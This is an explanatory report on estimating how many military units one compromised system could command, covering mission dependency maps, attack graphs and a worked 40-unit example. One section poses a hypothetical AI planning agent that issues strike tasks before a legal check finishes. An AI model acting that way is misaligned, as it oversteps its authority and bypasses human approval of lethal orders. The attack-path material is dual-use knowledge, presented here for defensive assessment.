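# Estimating how much of a military force one compromised system could command

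## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Command reach is the number of units in a military force that one compromised computer system could cause to act, either by sending them orders itself or by leading someone else to send them. An assessor, who may be an engineer, a security tester or a staff officer, estimates this number to show a commander how much of the force depends on a single system. The estimate matters more as armed forces connect their sensors, headquarters, planning software and weapons through shared networks and add AI agents to them.

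### How information and orders travel

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, defines command and control in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces assigned to a mission. In practice it is a loop of messages. A sensor, such as a radar or a drone's camera, detects an object and reports it to a headquarters. Staff there compare the report with others and work out what the object is and where it is heading. Planners or planning software list possible responses, a commander picks one, and a control system turns the choice into an order for a particular ship, aircraft or missile battery (a group of launchers with its crew). The unit acts and reports back to the headquarters.

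Analysts in American operations centres still combine much of their data by hand. They read data from several systems on several screens and retype them into another system, partly because the data have different secrecy levels and formats. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis. In 2019 the US Department of Defense (DoD) set out to let data pass between systems on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace without retyping. Six years later, GAO found that the department still had no framework for guiding the spending or measuring progress.

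The US Army has gone further with one part of this, a battlefield system named Next Generation Command and Control. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes it as four layers: radios and satellite links that move data, computers that store it, a common data layer, and the applications soldiers use, all of which draw on that data layer. It will replace separate systems for fires (artillery and missile strikes), logistics and airspace, according to Military Times (2026). When Army leaders showed it to reporters in the summer of 2026, it held more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, though GAO found no detailed schedule supporting that date.

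Retyping data is slow, but it means that false data in one system reach the next only if a person copies them across, which a tired analyst may well do. With a common data layer, other applications can read what one application writes without anyone copying it. The Army met this problem in its first prototype. In a September 2025 memo quoted by The Sunday Guardian, its chief technology officer wrote, "We cannot control who sees what". The Army has since fixed the flaws, its chief information officer told reporters (Collins, 2025). During one later test, monitoring tools noticed odd behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators worked out whether anyone had compromised it. To estimate command reach, an assessor would want to know how many units that application could have affected before the tools caught it.

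### Nodes, paths and blast radius

DoD's *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016) defines a network as a group of entities made up of nodes and the connections that link them. Its nodes are assets of any kind, including people. For estimating command reach, it works better to define a node more narrowly, as any computer system, terminal or software agent connected to the military network. A unit is a part of the force that can receive a task, such as an aircraft, a battery or a ship. Tasking means giving a unit an order that it carries out, which includes an order to turn round and fly home but excludes any order that a crew refuses or never receives.

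Nodes and links form a graph, which an assessor can draw as dots joined by lines. A path is a chain of links in which each link begins at the node where the previous one ended. If a planning tool connects to a database, and the database connects to an air control station, a path of two links runs from the planning tool to the station, even though no one connected the two directly. Such paths are easy to overlook because the people who install each link usually see only its two ends.

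Security specialists use "blast radius" for everything that one compromise can affect, including files, accounts, services and money. Command reach is the part of the blast radius made up of units that take orders. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak argues that an AI agent's blast radius follows from its effective capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, and that a warning in its instructions removes none of them. Her example is a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the recovery data. She writes about coding agents, but the rule also applies to a military network, where an agent with a working connection to a launcher's control system has that connection whatever its instructions forbid.

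### What mission assurance covers

Armed forces already have an official process for identifying the assets their missions cannot do without. DoD calls it mission assurance, the work of keeping the people, equipment, networks and supplies behind essential missions functioning under any conditions. Directive 3020.40, the 2016 document that also contains the definition of a network, sets the policy and its four goals. These are to identify and rank critical missions and the assets that support them, build a common way of managing the risks, use that analysis to choose how to reduce them, and work with partners outside the department. The owners of each critical mission decide how much risk they will accept.

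Instruction 3020.45, DoD's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), implements the policy through four processes: identification, assessment, risk management and monitoring. Each part of the department must repeat the identification process for every strategic mission every three years. The directive is still on the official list kept by the Department of War (DoW), as the Defense Department now calls itself. In March 2026 the Air Force applied the same four processes to its own assets in its instruction *Mission Assurance* (2026).

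Under DoD Instruction 3020.45, officials rank assets by what would happen if they stopped working. The top tier of "task critical assets" contains those whose loss, incapacitation or disruption would make a strategic mission fail, and the next tier contains those whose loss would badly degrade it. DoD gives the example of a cargo operation that needs four locomotives. Losing any one would make the operation miss its target, so the four together count as a single critical asset.

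An assessor of command reach asks what an asset could order if it kept running and acted against its owners. Ranking assets this way can produce the opposite order from ranking them by the effect of their loss, as mission assurance does. If a planning agent stops, staff may be able to plan by hand for a day with little disruption. If the same agent kept running and acted against its owners, it might be able to reach every unit in the force. DoD does have mission assurance assessors look for threats that could deceive an asset as well as destroy it, but only for assets already selected because their loss would matter. The U.S. Air Force states that mission assurance concerns the protection and continued function of assets, not the operational execution of missions. Mission assurance gives an assessor of command reach a good inventory to start from, but it doesn't include a figure for reach.

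### Four ways a node becomes compromised

A node is compromised when it acts against its owners' intent. The best-known cause is an intruder, meaning an outsider who gains control of the node. DoD defines a threat as an adversary with the intent, capability and opportunity to cause loss or damage, which describes an intruder exactly. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, told a conference in September 2026 that the ways an adversary could use cyber agents were "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity", according to a DefenseScoop report, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

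An insider is someone with a legitimate account who misuses it. DoD runs a separate insider-threat programme and uses its reports for mission assurance. A fault is a bug, a broken component, or a wrong entry by an honest user.

The newest cause is an AI agent (software built on an AI model that acts on its own towards a goal) pursuing something its users did not want. Suppose staff tell a planning agent to shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it, and the agent starts sending out tasks before the legal check has finished. DoD's definition of a threat does not cover this case because no adversary was involved, and an engineer would not find a broken component.

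For all four, the estimate of reach runs along much the same lines. David Alberts and Jimmie McEver, two researchers on command and control, make the general point in *Cyber Risk to Mission Analysis* (2025). They treat the risk that computer failures pose to a mission as an "all hazard" risk, concerned with the consequences for the mission and not with why the system failed. They set two incidents side by side, both involving the notices that warn pilots of closed runways and other dangers:

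- In November 2022 a cyber-attack corrupted the data in a commercial tool for handling the notices, and the company took it offline. An airline that flies passengers for the US military had no other notices that it trusted. It delayed and cancelled flights, and the outage of about 14 hours held up some 1,100 passengers.
- In January 2023 an input error corrupted the notice system of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil aviation regulator, which stopped departures until it could trust the data again. Airlines cancelled about 1,300 flights and delayed about 10,000.

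The causes differed, but in both cases people could no longer trust the data and aircraft stayed on the ground. How far the trouble spread depended on who relied on which system. Military airlift kept flying during the second incident because DoD maintained its own notice system.

Neither incident involved a false order, so together they support the argument only for the loss of services. The argument for orders is simpler, because a link from a node to a unit carries messages regardless of who or what wrote them. An assessor can therefore draw one map of the links and use it for all four causes.

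The causes differ in where they start and what happens next. An intruder often has to take over further systems one at a time, risking discovery at each step, so the result depends on weaknesses along the way. An insider starts with one person's account and the trust of that person's colleagues. A fault has no aim and affects whichever units the error happens to reach, so the estimate is an upper limit, and most faults will fall far below it.

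An AI agent already has legitimate access, because its owners had to grant it for the agent to be useful. It also has an audience of people and programs that routinely read its output and act on it. Tucker (2026), for example, reported on a new tool meant to give commanders target options "within seconds". The agent can affect units without breaking into anything, so defences designed to detect break-ins may find nothing unusual. An intruder who seized the agent's node would gain the same access and audience, so an estimate for a misbehaving agent is also a minimum for that intruder.

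This analysis assumes that a node has been compromised and does not estimate how likely that is. Alberts and McEver make risk depend on both the likelihood of a failure and its impact on the mission, and command reach helps estimate only the impact. A node with a reach of 40 units and excellent protection may therefore deserve less worry than a badly protected one with a reach of ten.

### Four measures of reach

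"Could command" has several meanings, and an assessor who does not choose one will produce a number that nobody can check. Four measures distinguish these meanings. Let *F* be the set of all units in the force, *c* the compromised node, and *s(u)* the system that controls unit *u*.

Network reach is the set of units whose controlling system the node can connect to, directly or through other systems:

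$$R_{\text{net}}(c)=\{u\in F : \text{a path runs from } c \text{ to } s(u)\}$$

Intrusion reach is the set of units whose controlling system an intruder could take over, starting from the node:

$$R_{\text{int}}(c)=\{u\in F : \text{an intruder at } c \text{ could take over } s(u)\}$$

Direct command reach is the set of units that would carry out an order from the node with no further person approving it:

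$$R_{\text{dir}}(c)=\{u\in F : u \text{ would obey an order from } c \text{ without further approval}\}$$

Influence reach is the expected number of units that people or other agents would task because they accept the node's output:

$$R_{\text{inf}}(c)=\sum_{u\in F} P(\text{a person or agent tasks } u \text{ because of } c\text{'s output})$$

The first three are lists of units, which an assessor can count and divide by the size of the force to get a share. If the map of links is complete, intrusion reach and direct command reach lie inside network reach, because neither a break-in nor an order can travel where no path exists. Neither has to contain the other, since a control system may accept orders from a node that could never take it over, and an intruder may take over a system that would have rejected the node's orders.

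Influence reach can extend beyond the network. An officer who reads a false report on a screen can order a ship out by telephone, even if the ship has no computer link.

Influence reach is an average, so it doesn't show how much the outcome could vary. If ten units each have a 0.3 probability of receiving a task because of the node's output, the expected number tasked is 3, whether ten officers decide separately or one officer decides for all ten. But if one officer decides, the actual number is either zero or ten. An assessor who reports influence reach should therefore give the worst plausible outcome beside the average. The assessor should also state the period each measure covers, since more units will receive orders in a week than in an hour.

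The measures also count every unit equally, whether it is a small drone or a ship, so a total is of little use without a list of the unit types it includes.

### An imagined force of 40 units

The force described here is invented and small enough to check by hand, which makes it possible to apply each method to the same case and compare the answers. It has 40 units under four control systems, plus a shared data layer and an AI planning agent. The agent is the node assumed to be compromised.

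| Controlling system | Units it controls | Number | Path from the planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking server | Uncrewed aircraft | 4 | Direct link |
| Air control station | Crewed aircraft | 20 | Through the data layer |
| Fires system | Missile batteries | 10 | Direct link |
| Naval system | Ships | 6 | Through the fires system, 09:00–10:00 and 15:00–16:00 only |

The map has five links. The agent connects to the data layer, the tasking server and the fires system. The data layer connects to the air control station, and the fires system connects to the naval system for one hour in the morning and one in the afternoon. The data layer has the same role as the common data layer in the Army's new system, but the imagined force keeps its control systems separate, while the Army plans to merge several of its own. A real network with fewer divisions might have even shorter paths.

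Network reach follows by tracing the paths. The two direct links from the agent to control systems lead to 4 uncrewed aircraft and 10 batteries, 14 units in all. The path through the data layer adds 20 crewed aircraft, half the force, and all 20 depend on the single link between the data layer and the air control station. The path through the fires system adds the 6 ships. Counting every link that opens at some time in the day,

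$$|R_{\text{net}}(\text{agent})| = 4 + 10 + 20 + 6 = 40$$

or 40 of 40 units. That is a count of possible connections, and a connection to a control system is a long way from an order that a crew obeys. The later steps of the assessment ask how much of the 40 is real.

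## Mapping which systems each mission depends on

The count of 40 came from a drawing of five links that doesn't show what the force is trying to achieve. In mission assurance, assessors start by listing what the force has to accomplish, then work down, layer by layer, to the computers it needs. The resulting chart is called a mission dependency map. Where a force already has one, the easiest way to estimate command reach would be to read it off the map.

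### How crown jewels analysis works

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a mapping procedure called crown jewels analysis. A crown jewel is a device whose failure, or "failure to perform as intended", can make a mission fail. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (2023) dates the practice to the late 2000s. MITRE (2015) reported that its staff had applied the procedure to ten systems, including work for a foreign military.

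Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, set out the steps with examples from power, water and cooling plants:

1. List the mission objectives, meaning the outcomes the organisation has to produce, such as uninterrupted power for critical systems.
2. List the operational tasks that achieve each objective, such as collecting readings from equipment.
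3. List the system functions each task needs. Some are obvious, like polling devices for data, while others run in the background, like checking logins or keeping clocks in step.
4. List the assets that provide each function: servers, workstations, controllers, switches, firewalls.
5. Weight each dependency. Experts from the organisation judge how badly the loss of the lower item would hurt the one above it. They use four levels: total mission failure (Level I), significant degradation (II), partial capability loss (III), and negligible or no loss (IV). The assessor then ranks the items in each layer by their importance to all the objectives together.
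6. Simulate the failure of one or more assets and follow the damage up through the layers. MITRE's name for this step is mission impact analysis.

In one example, the gateway between a power company's office computers and its control equipment fails. Operators can no longer monitor the distribution of electricity, and the company may become less able to supply power safely. Considering the failure of two assets together can reveal problems that considering each alone would miss. If either of two servers can do a job, losing one has little effect, but losing both stops the task.

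Most of the effort goes into finding out what depends on what. In many organisations, according to Kertzner and colleagues, no single person knows everything that relies on a given asset, so the assessor has to talk to managers, operators, engineers and network administrators. For example, *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) uses a dependency model of an industrial control system with 452 elements, which researchers assembled from workshops with 36 experts.

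### Interviews or logs

An assessor can also infer dependencies from the records computers leave behind. Schulz, Kotson and Zipkin (2015) surveyed twelve tools and compared the two approaches in *Cyber Network Mission Dependencies*, a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military.

Experts understand what a mission is for and can name alternatives when a system fails, such as emailing a document if the shared folder goes down. Their maps are also easy to read. But interviews are slow, the resulting map shows only one point in time, and its quality depends on picking the right people. An expert might list her own workstation and the databases she uses but forget the network equipment between them or the service that logs her in.

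Software that reads logs and network traffic works faster than experts, detects new machines when they join, and can find dependencies that no expert would think of. One Lincoln Laboratory tool uses directories and financial records to identify each employee's projects, then uses login records to find the systems those employees rely on. The resulting maps are noisy and incomplete. Users rarely log in to a switch or a firewall, so a map built from login records leaves those out. Logs also show only the systems people used, not the backups they would have used instead.

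Schulz and colleagues thought it would work best for experts to link missions to capabilities, such as email or document sharing, and for software to link those capabilities to machines. None of the twelve tools did this. Only two linked machines to missions automatically, and neither could map the whole network.

Both approaches can miss links that matter for command reach. Suppose the planning agent in the 40-unit force has never used its link to the fires system. The link won't appear in the logs, and an expert has no reason to mention it because no mission needs it, but a compromised agent could still use it. Logs can also miss a link in regular use. The link from the fires system to the naval system is open for only two hours a day, so software that collected traffic only between 10:00 and 15:00 would miss the path to the six ships.

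The survey's third proposed approach is to disturb or switch off an asset and see what stops working. Netflix does something similar with a program that randomly disables the company's live systems, to force its engineers to build services that survive. The approach would catch dependencies that experts forget and dependencies missing from logs. It wouldn't find the agent's unused link, since nothing stops working when an unused link goes down.

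### Gaps in the maps, in 2015 and now

Schulz and colleagues found four gaps in the tools they surveyed. The expert-built maps were static, and no mapping effort tracked how dependencies changed over time. Every tool covered only missions that run continuously or repeatedly, leaving out "acute" missions, which a force carries out once in response to an event. Nobody had worked out how to protect the finished map, which would contain everything an enemy needed to cripple the missions on it.

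Buchanan, Larkin and D'Amico (2012) had already warned in *Mission assurance proof-of-concept* that manual maps quickly go out of date, and had built Camus, a tool that fills in its model from data already on the network. According to the survey, Camus detects changes over time, yet no effort accounted for them. This is probably because the survey's standard also required a record of past dependencies and a new analysis that finishes before the mission or the network changes again.

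In *Prioritising Mission Survivability Through Defensive Cyber Operations*, Sobb and Turnbull (2026) reviewed methods for mapping and protecting missions and found no general approach that an organisation could repeat as its missions changed. They propose a repeating cycle of analysing the mission and its network, defending it, turning the lessons into policy, and rebuilding the weak parts. Their worked example, an imagined emergency call centre under a ransomware attack, goes through the cycle only once, so there is no evidence yet that the second map would be ready in time to be useful. They also repeat an older warning that defence departments own only a fraction of the infrastructure their missions depend on, so a map built up from military equipment leaves out the rest.

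Alberts and McEver deal with change differently. They argue that the critical assets depend on the plan, so they draw a separate set for each plan a force may have, whether primary, alternative, contingency or emergency. They advise planners to make the sets overlap as little as possible. As damage to the primary plan's assets builds up, the plan's expected result falls, and the commander should switch once the alternative would do better. This gives an assessor several maps and a rule for moving between them. But planners have to write every plan in advance, so the method doesn't help much when a force re-pairs its units during an operation.

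Vasilescu (2026) found in *Cyber Key Terrain* that NATO's published doctrine on cyberspace operations has no formal framework for identifying the systems that matter most, and contains little about change beyond the remark that cyberspace is "in constant flux".

Existing mapping methods still suit one-off missions poorly. Sobb and Turnbull designed their cycle for organisations whose work continues over long periods, as the 2015 tools also assumed. In *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022) judged it impractical to assess every system and mission in the US Air Force and offered a lighter method that takes a few months. That is quick for the field but far too slow for a rescue that starts the next day. In such a hurried operation, staff may also connect a new system without anyone mapping the dependencies.

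The map needs protection, but there is also pressure to share it widely. *Towards the operationalization of mission-centric frameworks for cyber security risk management* (Mancini, Endregard and Painchaud, 2025) describes a mapping tool that the Royal Canadian Air Force now uses. Authorised users can open it from any unclassified computer on the defence department's main network, because spreadsheets could not cope with the amount of data and many organisations had to contribute. Mancini and colleagues list four obstacles to adopting such methods: little appetite for them, standards that set goals without explaining how to meet them, a lack of tools, and confusion over who is responsible for what. They do not list theft of the map. In Alberts and McEver's model, attackers choose targets according to what they believe matters, so a stolen map would correct their mistakes. An estimate of command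 reach needs at least as much protection, because it ranks the systems an enemy would most like to control.

Generative AI may make mapping easier. According to an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, AI tools can now automate much of the work. An AI agent doing this work would need to read data from across the force, and would then hold the whole map.

### A rescue mission in a NATO scenario

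Three MITRE researchers published the most useful example for an assessor. It uses a fictional scenario that NATO supplied in May 2015, when it asked companies and researchers for tools to help commanders understand cyber-attacks. A NATO-led coalition is supporting the country of Appelestan, and hostile Oranjeland has broken into the coalition's network to steal information. An administrator notices odd activity on a server that runs ICC, the coalition's command and control software. The same server hosts the chat service that staff use to arrange most medical evacuations. A mission is about to start, and the commander must decide whether to disconnect the server.

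In *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness*, Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo modeled a search and rescue mission from this scenario as a graph, with layers running from the mission through objectives, tasks and functions to assets. Each line has a criticality from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for Level I, and a logical rule. Under an AND rule, a task needs everything below it, while under an OR rule it needs only one of several things, such as the main ICC server or its backup.

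They stored the graph in a database and queried it in both directions. Starting from a mission, they could list everything it needs. This turned up single points of failure, including the service that delivers the air tasking order (the document that assigns missions to aircraft) and one radar antenna. Starting from an asset, they could find everything that would suffer if it failed:

- Without the wideband satellite link, the rescuers lose the target's position, but voice communications survive because they have a backup.
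- Without the ICC server, the shared picture of the battlefield goes down, and the target's position goes with it. Planning and the medical evacuation are partly lost, and Heinbockel and colleagues count the whole rescue as a critical failure.

That last step is severe because it turns a partial loss of one objective into a failure of the whole mission. The model's builders also say it is incomplete. Even so, it gives the commander concrete information about how disconnecting a system would harm the mission. Defenders need this because, as Schulz and colleagues point out, all but the most highly trained tend to disconnect a suspect machine, which can do more harm to the mission than the attacker intended.

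The commander could also have left the server running with an intruder inside it, but the model can't estimate the harm from that. The scenario includes stolen data as a harm, but not the possibility that whoever controls a command and control server might send a rescue crew to the wrong place. Similarly, the model covers what happens if the air tasking order never arrives, but not what happens if a false one does.

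### Scoring the 40-unit force

The imagined force has three objectives, which its commanders weight by importance: defending the airspace (0.5), watching the coast (0.3) and escorting supply ships (0.2). For each asset, experts estimate how much of each objective the force would lose if the asset stopped working, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete failure). These scores stand in for the four levels and already account for the tasks and functions in between.

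*Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (2017) describes the next step as letting the priority of each objective trickle down the graph to the assets. With $w_i$ for the weight of objective $i$ and $\ell_i(a)$ for the loss score of asset $a$, the overall score is

$$L(a)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(a)$$

| Asset | Airspace (0.5) | Coast (0.3) | Escort (0.2) | Overall loss score |
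|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data layer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.77 |
| Tasking server | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 + 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.46 |
| AI planning agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.13 |

The agent ranks last because staff can plan without it. In the NATO model's terms, planning has an OR rule because either the agent or the staff can do it. Ranking by reach would put the agent first. If traffic flows only in the directions shown on the map of links, the agent has a path to all 40 units, the data layer to 20, and the tasking server to the 4 aircraft it controls.

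This matters because Kertzner and colleagues recommend the method for deciding where to focus security assessments when there are too many devices to assess them all. At 0.13, the agent would probably not be assessed. *Crown Jewels Analysis using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (2021) describes the same mistake with a print server. An organisation may rate the server as unimportant because losing it does little harm, even though an intruder could use it to reach a crown jewel one or two links away.

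### Whether the definition already covers misuse

A defender of crown jewels analysis could reply that its definition includes failure "to perform as intended", and an agent that sends crews the wrong orders is not performing as intended. Kertzner and colleagues also write that a control system counts as a crown jewel if its compromise could make an objective fail.

This reading of the definition is right, but the scoring is a problem. Kertzner and colleagues weight a dependency by asking how far the *loss* of the lower item would hurt the one above. Their simulation also treats a failed asset as one that no longer provides its function. An analyst who follows the instructions will ask the experts what happens without the agent, and they will answer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

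The first thing to add is a second question: what happens if the asset keeps running but its output is wrong? Other methods already cover something similar. *MATRA* (2026), a method for finding the weak points of AI agents, rates the impact on each asset separately for secrecy, correctness and availability. *Mission Aware Cyber-Physical Security* describes how to find components that would destabilise a mission if compromised. Alberts and McEver give the example of an attacker who changes the fuel depot locations in a logistics database, so that units move to the wrong places while every system appears to work.

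Suppose the experts also score each asset in the imagined force on the assumption that it puts out wrong information or orders for a day and nobody notices. They give the agent 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three objectives, the data layer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the tasking server 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. With the same weights:

| Asset | Loss score | Misuse score | Network reach (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data layer | 0.77 | 0.84 | 20 |
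| Tasking server | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4 |
| AI planning agent | 0.13 | 0.78 | 40 |

The agent is now close to the top, and no assessor would skip it. This improvement takes only one more question per asset, but the map would need three more changes before it could support an estimate of command reach.

The analyst has to record where an asset's output goes as well as who needs it, because a dependency map has a line only where a mission relies on something. If staff normally enter targets into the fires system by hand, the experts may draw no line between the agent and the ten missile batteries, even though the agent has a direct link to the system that controls them. Any misuse score that follows the map's lines will then leave the batteries out.

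Backups also need a different rule. The NATO model joins the two ICC servers with an OR, meaning either one is enough, so losing one has little effect. But if users accept messages from both, an intruder who controls either one can send false messages, unless someone compares the two.

Finally, the analyst needs a list of units and what each could be ordered to do. Mancini and colleagues object that criticality levels show how important a capability is but not why or how, so they use measurable conditions instead. In their example of Norway's air defence alert, which uses invented figures, radar reports must reach the control centre within 10 seconds and at least 80 per cent of the radars must be working. The analyst could add similar conditions about authority, such as "no battery fires on a task that a named officer has not approved". Without the list, the analyst can't distinguish the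 data layer from the agent by score. Their misuse scores are 0.84 and 0.78, although one has a path to twice as many units as the other. The scores also barely reflect misuse that falls outside the stated objectives. For example, an order that sent a crewed aircraft across a neutral country's border might do little harm to airspace defence, coastal watch or escort duty, and so score close to zero on all three.

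## Tracing the routes an intruder could take with attack graphs

A dependency map shows what a mission loses when a system fails. To estimate how far an intruder could get, an assessor needs an attack graph, which draws a line from one computer to another wherever control of the first would give an intruder control of the second. Attack graphs are useful mainly for finding chains of steps. For example, an intruder on the internet who cannot contact a database directly may still reach it by first taking over a web server that can.

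### What goes into the graph

Palma and Angelini's *It Is Time To Steer* (2023) lists two inputs to an attack graph. The first is a chart of which machines can connect to which, given the rules in firewalls (devices that allow or block traffic) and routers. The second is an inventory of machines and their known weaknesses, meaning flaws in software or settings that give an intruder some power the owners never intended. Public databases list thousands of these flaws, and a scanner, a program that probes machines over the network, reports which ones each machine seems to have.

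Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, describe in more detail what their tool, NetSPA, needed:

| Information | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines present and their weaknesses | A scan of each subnetwork | Automatic |
| What each weakness lets an intruder do | Public databases, plus optional expert notes | Automatic |
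| Allowed connections | Firewall rule files | Automatic |
| How the subnetworks join up | System administrator | By hand |
| Which machines manage others (optional) | System administrator | By hand |
| Value of each machine (optional) | System administrator | By hand |

For each weakness, the tool needs data on whether an intruder can use it from another machine and what level of control it gives. An expert could classify 90 to 100 weaknesses a day by reading their descriptions. For larger networks, Lippmann's team trained a statistical classifier on 215 hand-labelled examples. It was nearly always right about whether a weakness could be used from another machine, and right more than 90% of the time about the level of control.

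NetSPA's developers left out how difficult each weakness is to use because they couldn't get reliable data on it. They assumed the worst case, that an intruder who can connect to a machine with a weakness will take it over.

### Deriving the graph rule by rule

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) builds on MulVAL, a program that treats network security as a problem in logic. MulVAL represents scan results and firewall settings as facts, and general knowledge about intrusions as rules. It applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

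Two rules do most of the work. In simplified form, with *h* standing for any machine:

$$\text{controls}(h_1)\ \wedge\ \text{allowed}(h_1,h_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{can connect}(h_2)$$

$$\text{can connect}(h)\ \wedge\ \text{weak}(h)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{controls}(h)$$

The first rule is that an intruder who controls one machine can connect to any machine that the first can reach over the network. The second is that an intruder who can connect to a machine with a usable weakness gains control of it. MulVAL's versions of these rules also specify the vulnerable program, the channel it listens on and the user account the intruder gains.

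The attack graph records these steps, with a node for each fact and a node for each use of a rule. Removing any one of a rule's conditions blocks that step, but a fact still holds as long as any way of deriving it remains. In an example from Ou's team, an intruder on a web server has two ways to alter the files on a file server, so blocking only one of them does not protect the files.

In the 40-unit force, suppose the intruder starts in control of the planning agent, and a scan has found usable weaknesses in the tasking server and the fires system but none in the data layer, the air control station or the naval system.

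1. The agent has links to the data layer, the tasking server and the fires system, so by the first rule the intruder can connect to all three.
2. The tasking server and the fires system are weak, so by the second rule the intruder controls both.
3. The fires system has a link to the naval system for two hours a day, so during those hours the intruder can connect to the naval system.
4. The data layer and the naval system have no known weakness, so neither rule gives anything further and the derivation stops.

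The intruder never gets as far as connecting to the air control station, because the only link to it starts at the data layer. The tasking server controls 4 uncrewed aircraft and the fires system 10 missile batteries, so

$$|R_{\text{int}}(\text{agent})| = 4 + 10 = 14$$

or 14 of 40 units, 35% of the force, against a network reach of 40.

NetSPA can calculate the same answer directly. Administrators assign each machine a value, and the tool reports the total value of the machines an intruder could take as a percentage of the value of all machines. If the assessor sets each control system's value to the number of units it controls, and every other value to zero, the percentage is intrusion reach as a share of the force, here 100 × 14/40 = 35%. The assessor must first exclude machines that an intruder could only crash, which NetSPA counts by default, because a crashed control system sends no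 orders. The assessor must also decide whether taking over a control system requires administrator access or whether an ordinary user's access is enough.

### Why the first graphs grew so fast

Early attack graphs grew too large to be practical for networks of realistic size. When Ou's team tried one of the first tools on a network of 10 machines with five weaknesses each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

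In that tool, each node described the state of the entire network at one moment, including which weaknesses existed and which machines the intruder held. If *n* facts can each be true or false, the network has up to 2ⁿ states. Twenty facts allow about a million states, and 40 allow about a trillion. The tool also recorded the same intrusion many times, because each order of its steps was a separate route through the graph. Ten steps that do not depend on one another can happen in 3,628,800 orders.

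A logical attack graph avoids this by giving each fact its own node instead of each state. The method relies on the assumption that an intruder never loses a privilege once gained. No step can then undo another, so the order of the steps doesn't matter, and the list of facts can only grow until it contains every privilege on the network. The rule about connections takes the most computation, since the program may have to try it on every pair of machines. With *N* machines there are about *N*² pairs, so a network of 1,000 machines needs on the order of a million steps. Ou and colleagues proved that the graph's size grows no faster than *N*². They generated graphs for 1,000 simulated machines, all able to connect to one another, on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. The largest cases nearly filled the memory, and the running time grew a little faster than the square of the number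 of machines.

Real intruders lose privileges, for instance when defenders cut off a machine or an administrator changes a password. The graph can therefore include a set of systems that no intruder could hold at the same time. This overestimates how far an intrusion could reach, which is the safer error, but it matters when estimating how many units could receive orders at one moment. If defenders in the imagined force recover the fires system before 09:00, the link to the naval system opens too late for the intruder to use.

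In 2005, Lippmann and colleagues tested the attack-graph tool NetSPA on simulated networks of more than 40,000 machines and in field trials on three real networks, the largest with 3,400. In the trials, it identified a small number of stepping-stone machines that administrators had to fix to keep outsiders from getting further. Much of its speed came from working out possible connections between machines only when the graph needed them, and from treating machines with identical connections as a group.

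Later researchers returned to whole-network states for the detail they give, and looked for ways to handle the time and memory they require. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, split the work between computers in a cluster. For a network of 150 machines, a fifth of them with a weakness, the graph had 5.9 million states and 57 million edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes. Two computers, each running 40 parallel threads, finished in 137 seconds, half of which they spent merging their partial results. In a second experiment, four computers were slower than two because there was more to merge. Splitting the work helped mainly with memory. Li and Hale add that even logical graphs can overwhelm a single computer when the network is large.

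Palma and Angelini sampled routes at random so that an analyst can start work on a partial graph and know how closely it resembles the full one. This works well for questions about typical routes, but less well for estimating how much of a force an intruder could reach, because the sample could miss a rare route that is the only one leading to 20 aircraft.

Determining reach is also easier than the problem most of these tools are built to solve, because an assessor only needs to know whether at least one route leads to each control system, not every route. For a single starting node, the two rules above can determine this on a network of thousands of machines without a computing cluster.

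### Missing machines and missing links

A fast analysis can still be wrong if its data are incomplete. If the inventory for the 40-unit force left out the link from the agent to the fires system, MulVAL would apply its rules correctly but give an intrusion reach of 4 instead of 14.

Lippmann and colleagues explain how attack graphs can miss links. A scanner finds only the connections that firewalls allow from its location. Administrators often open a firewall to a single machine, and a scan run from anywhere else will not find that opening. Scanning from every part of the network would find more, but it becomes impractical as the network grows. NetSPA therefore reads the firewall rules directly, although the 2005 version could not read the rules in routers, which can block or allow traffic much as firewalls do. The team also found that vulnerability databases lacked some entries and contradicted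 one another about which software versions were affected.

These gaps are likely to be larger in a military network because each subnetwork needs its own scan, some are on ships or aircraft that are out of contact for days, and other organisations own much of the infrastructure. Palma and Angelini point out that a standard tool has to compute the graph again after any change to the network. In the DefenseScoop report quoted earlier, Lt. Gen. Stanton said that the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, and old software has many published flaws. The list of weaknesses will therefore be long, and some entries will be out of date by the time the graph is ready.

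### A test against two teams of attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, checked MulVAL's predictions against real intrusions, which they believed nobody had done before for any attack graph tool. They set up eight fictional organisations with a total of 199 machines. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from a networks unit of the Swedish armed forces, attacked them for 48 hours using only public tools and published weaknesses. The teams gained administrator-level control of 40 machines.

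MulVAL, working from the results of a commercial scanner, had sorted the machines in advance into those an outsider could and could not take over at that level:

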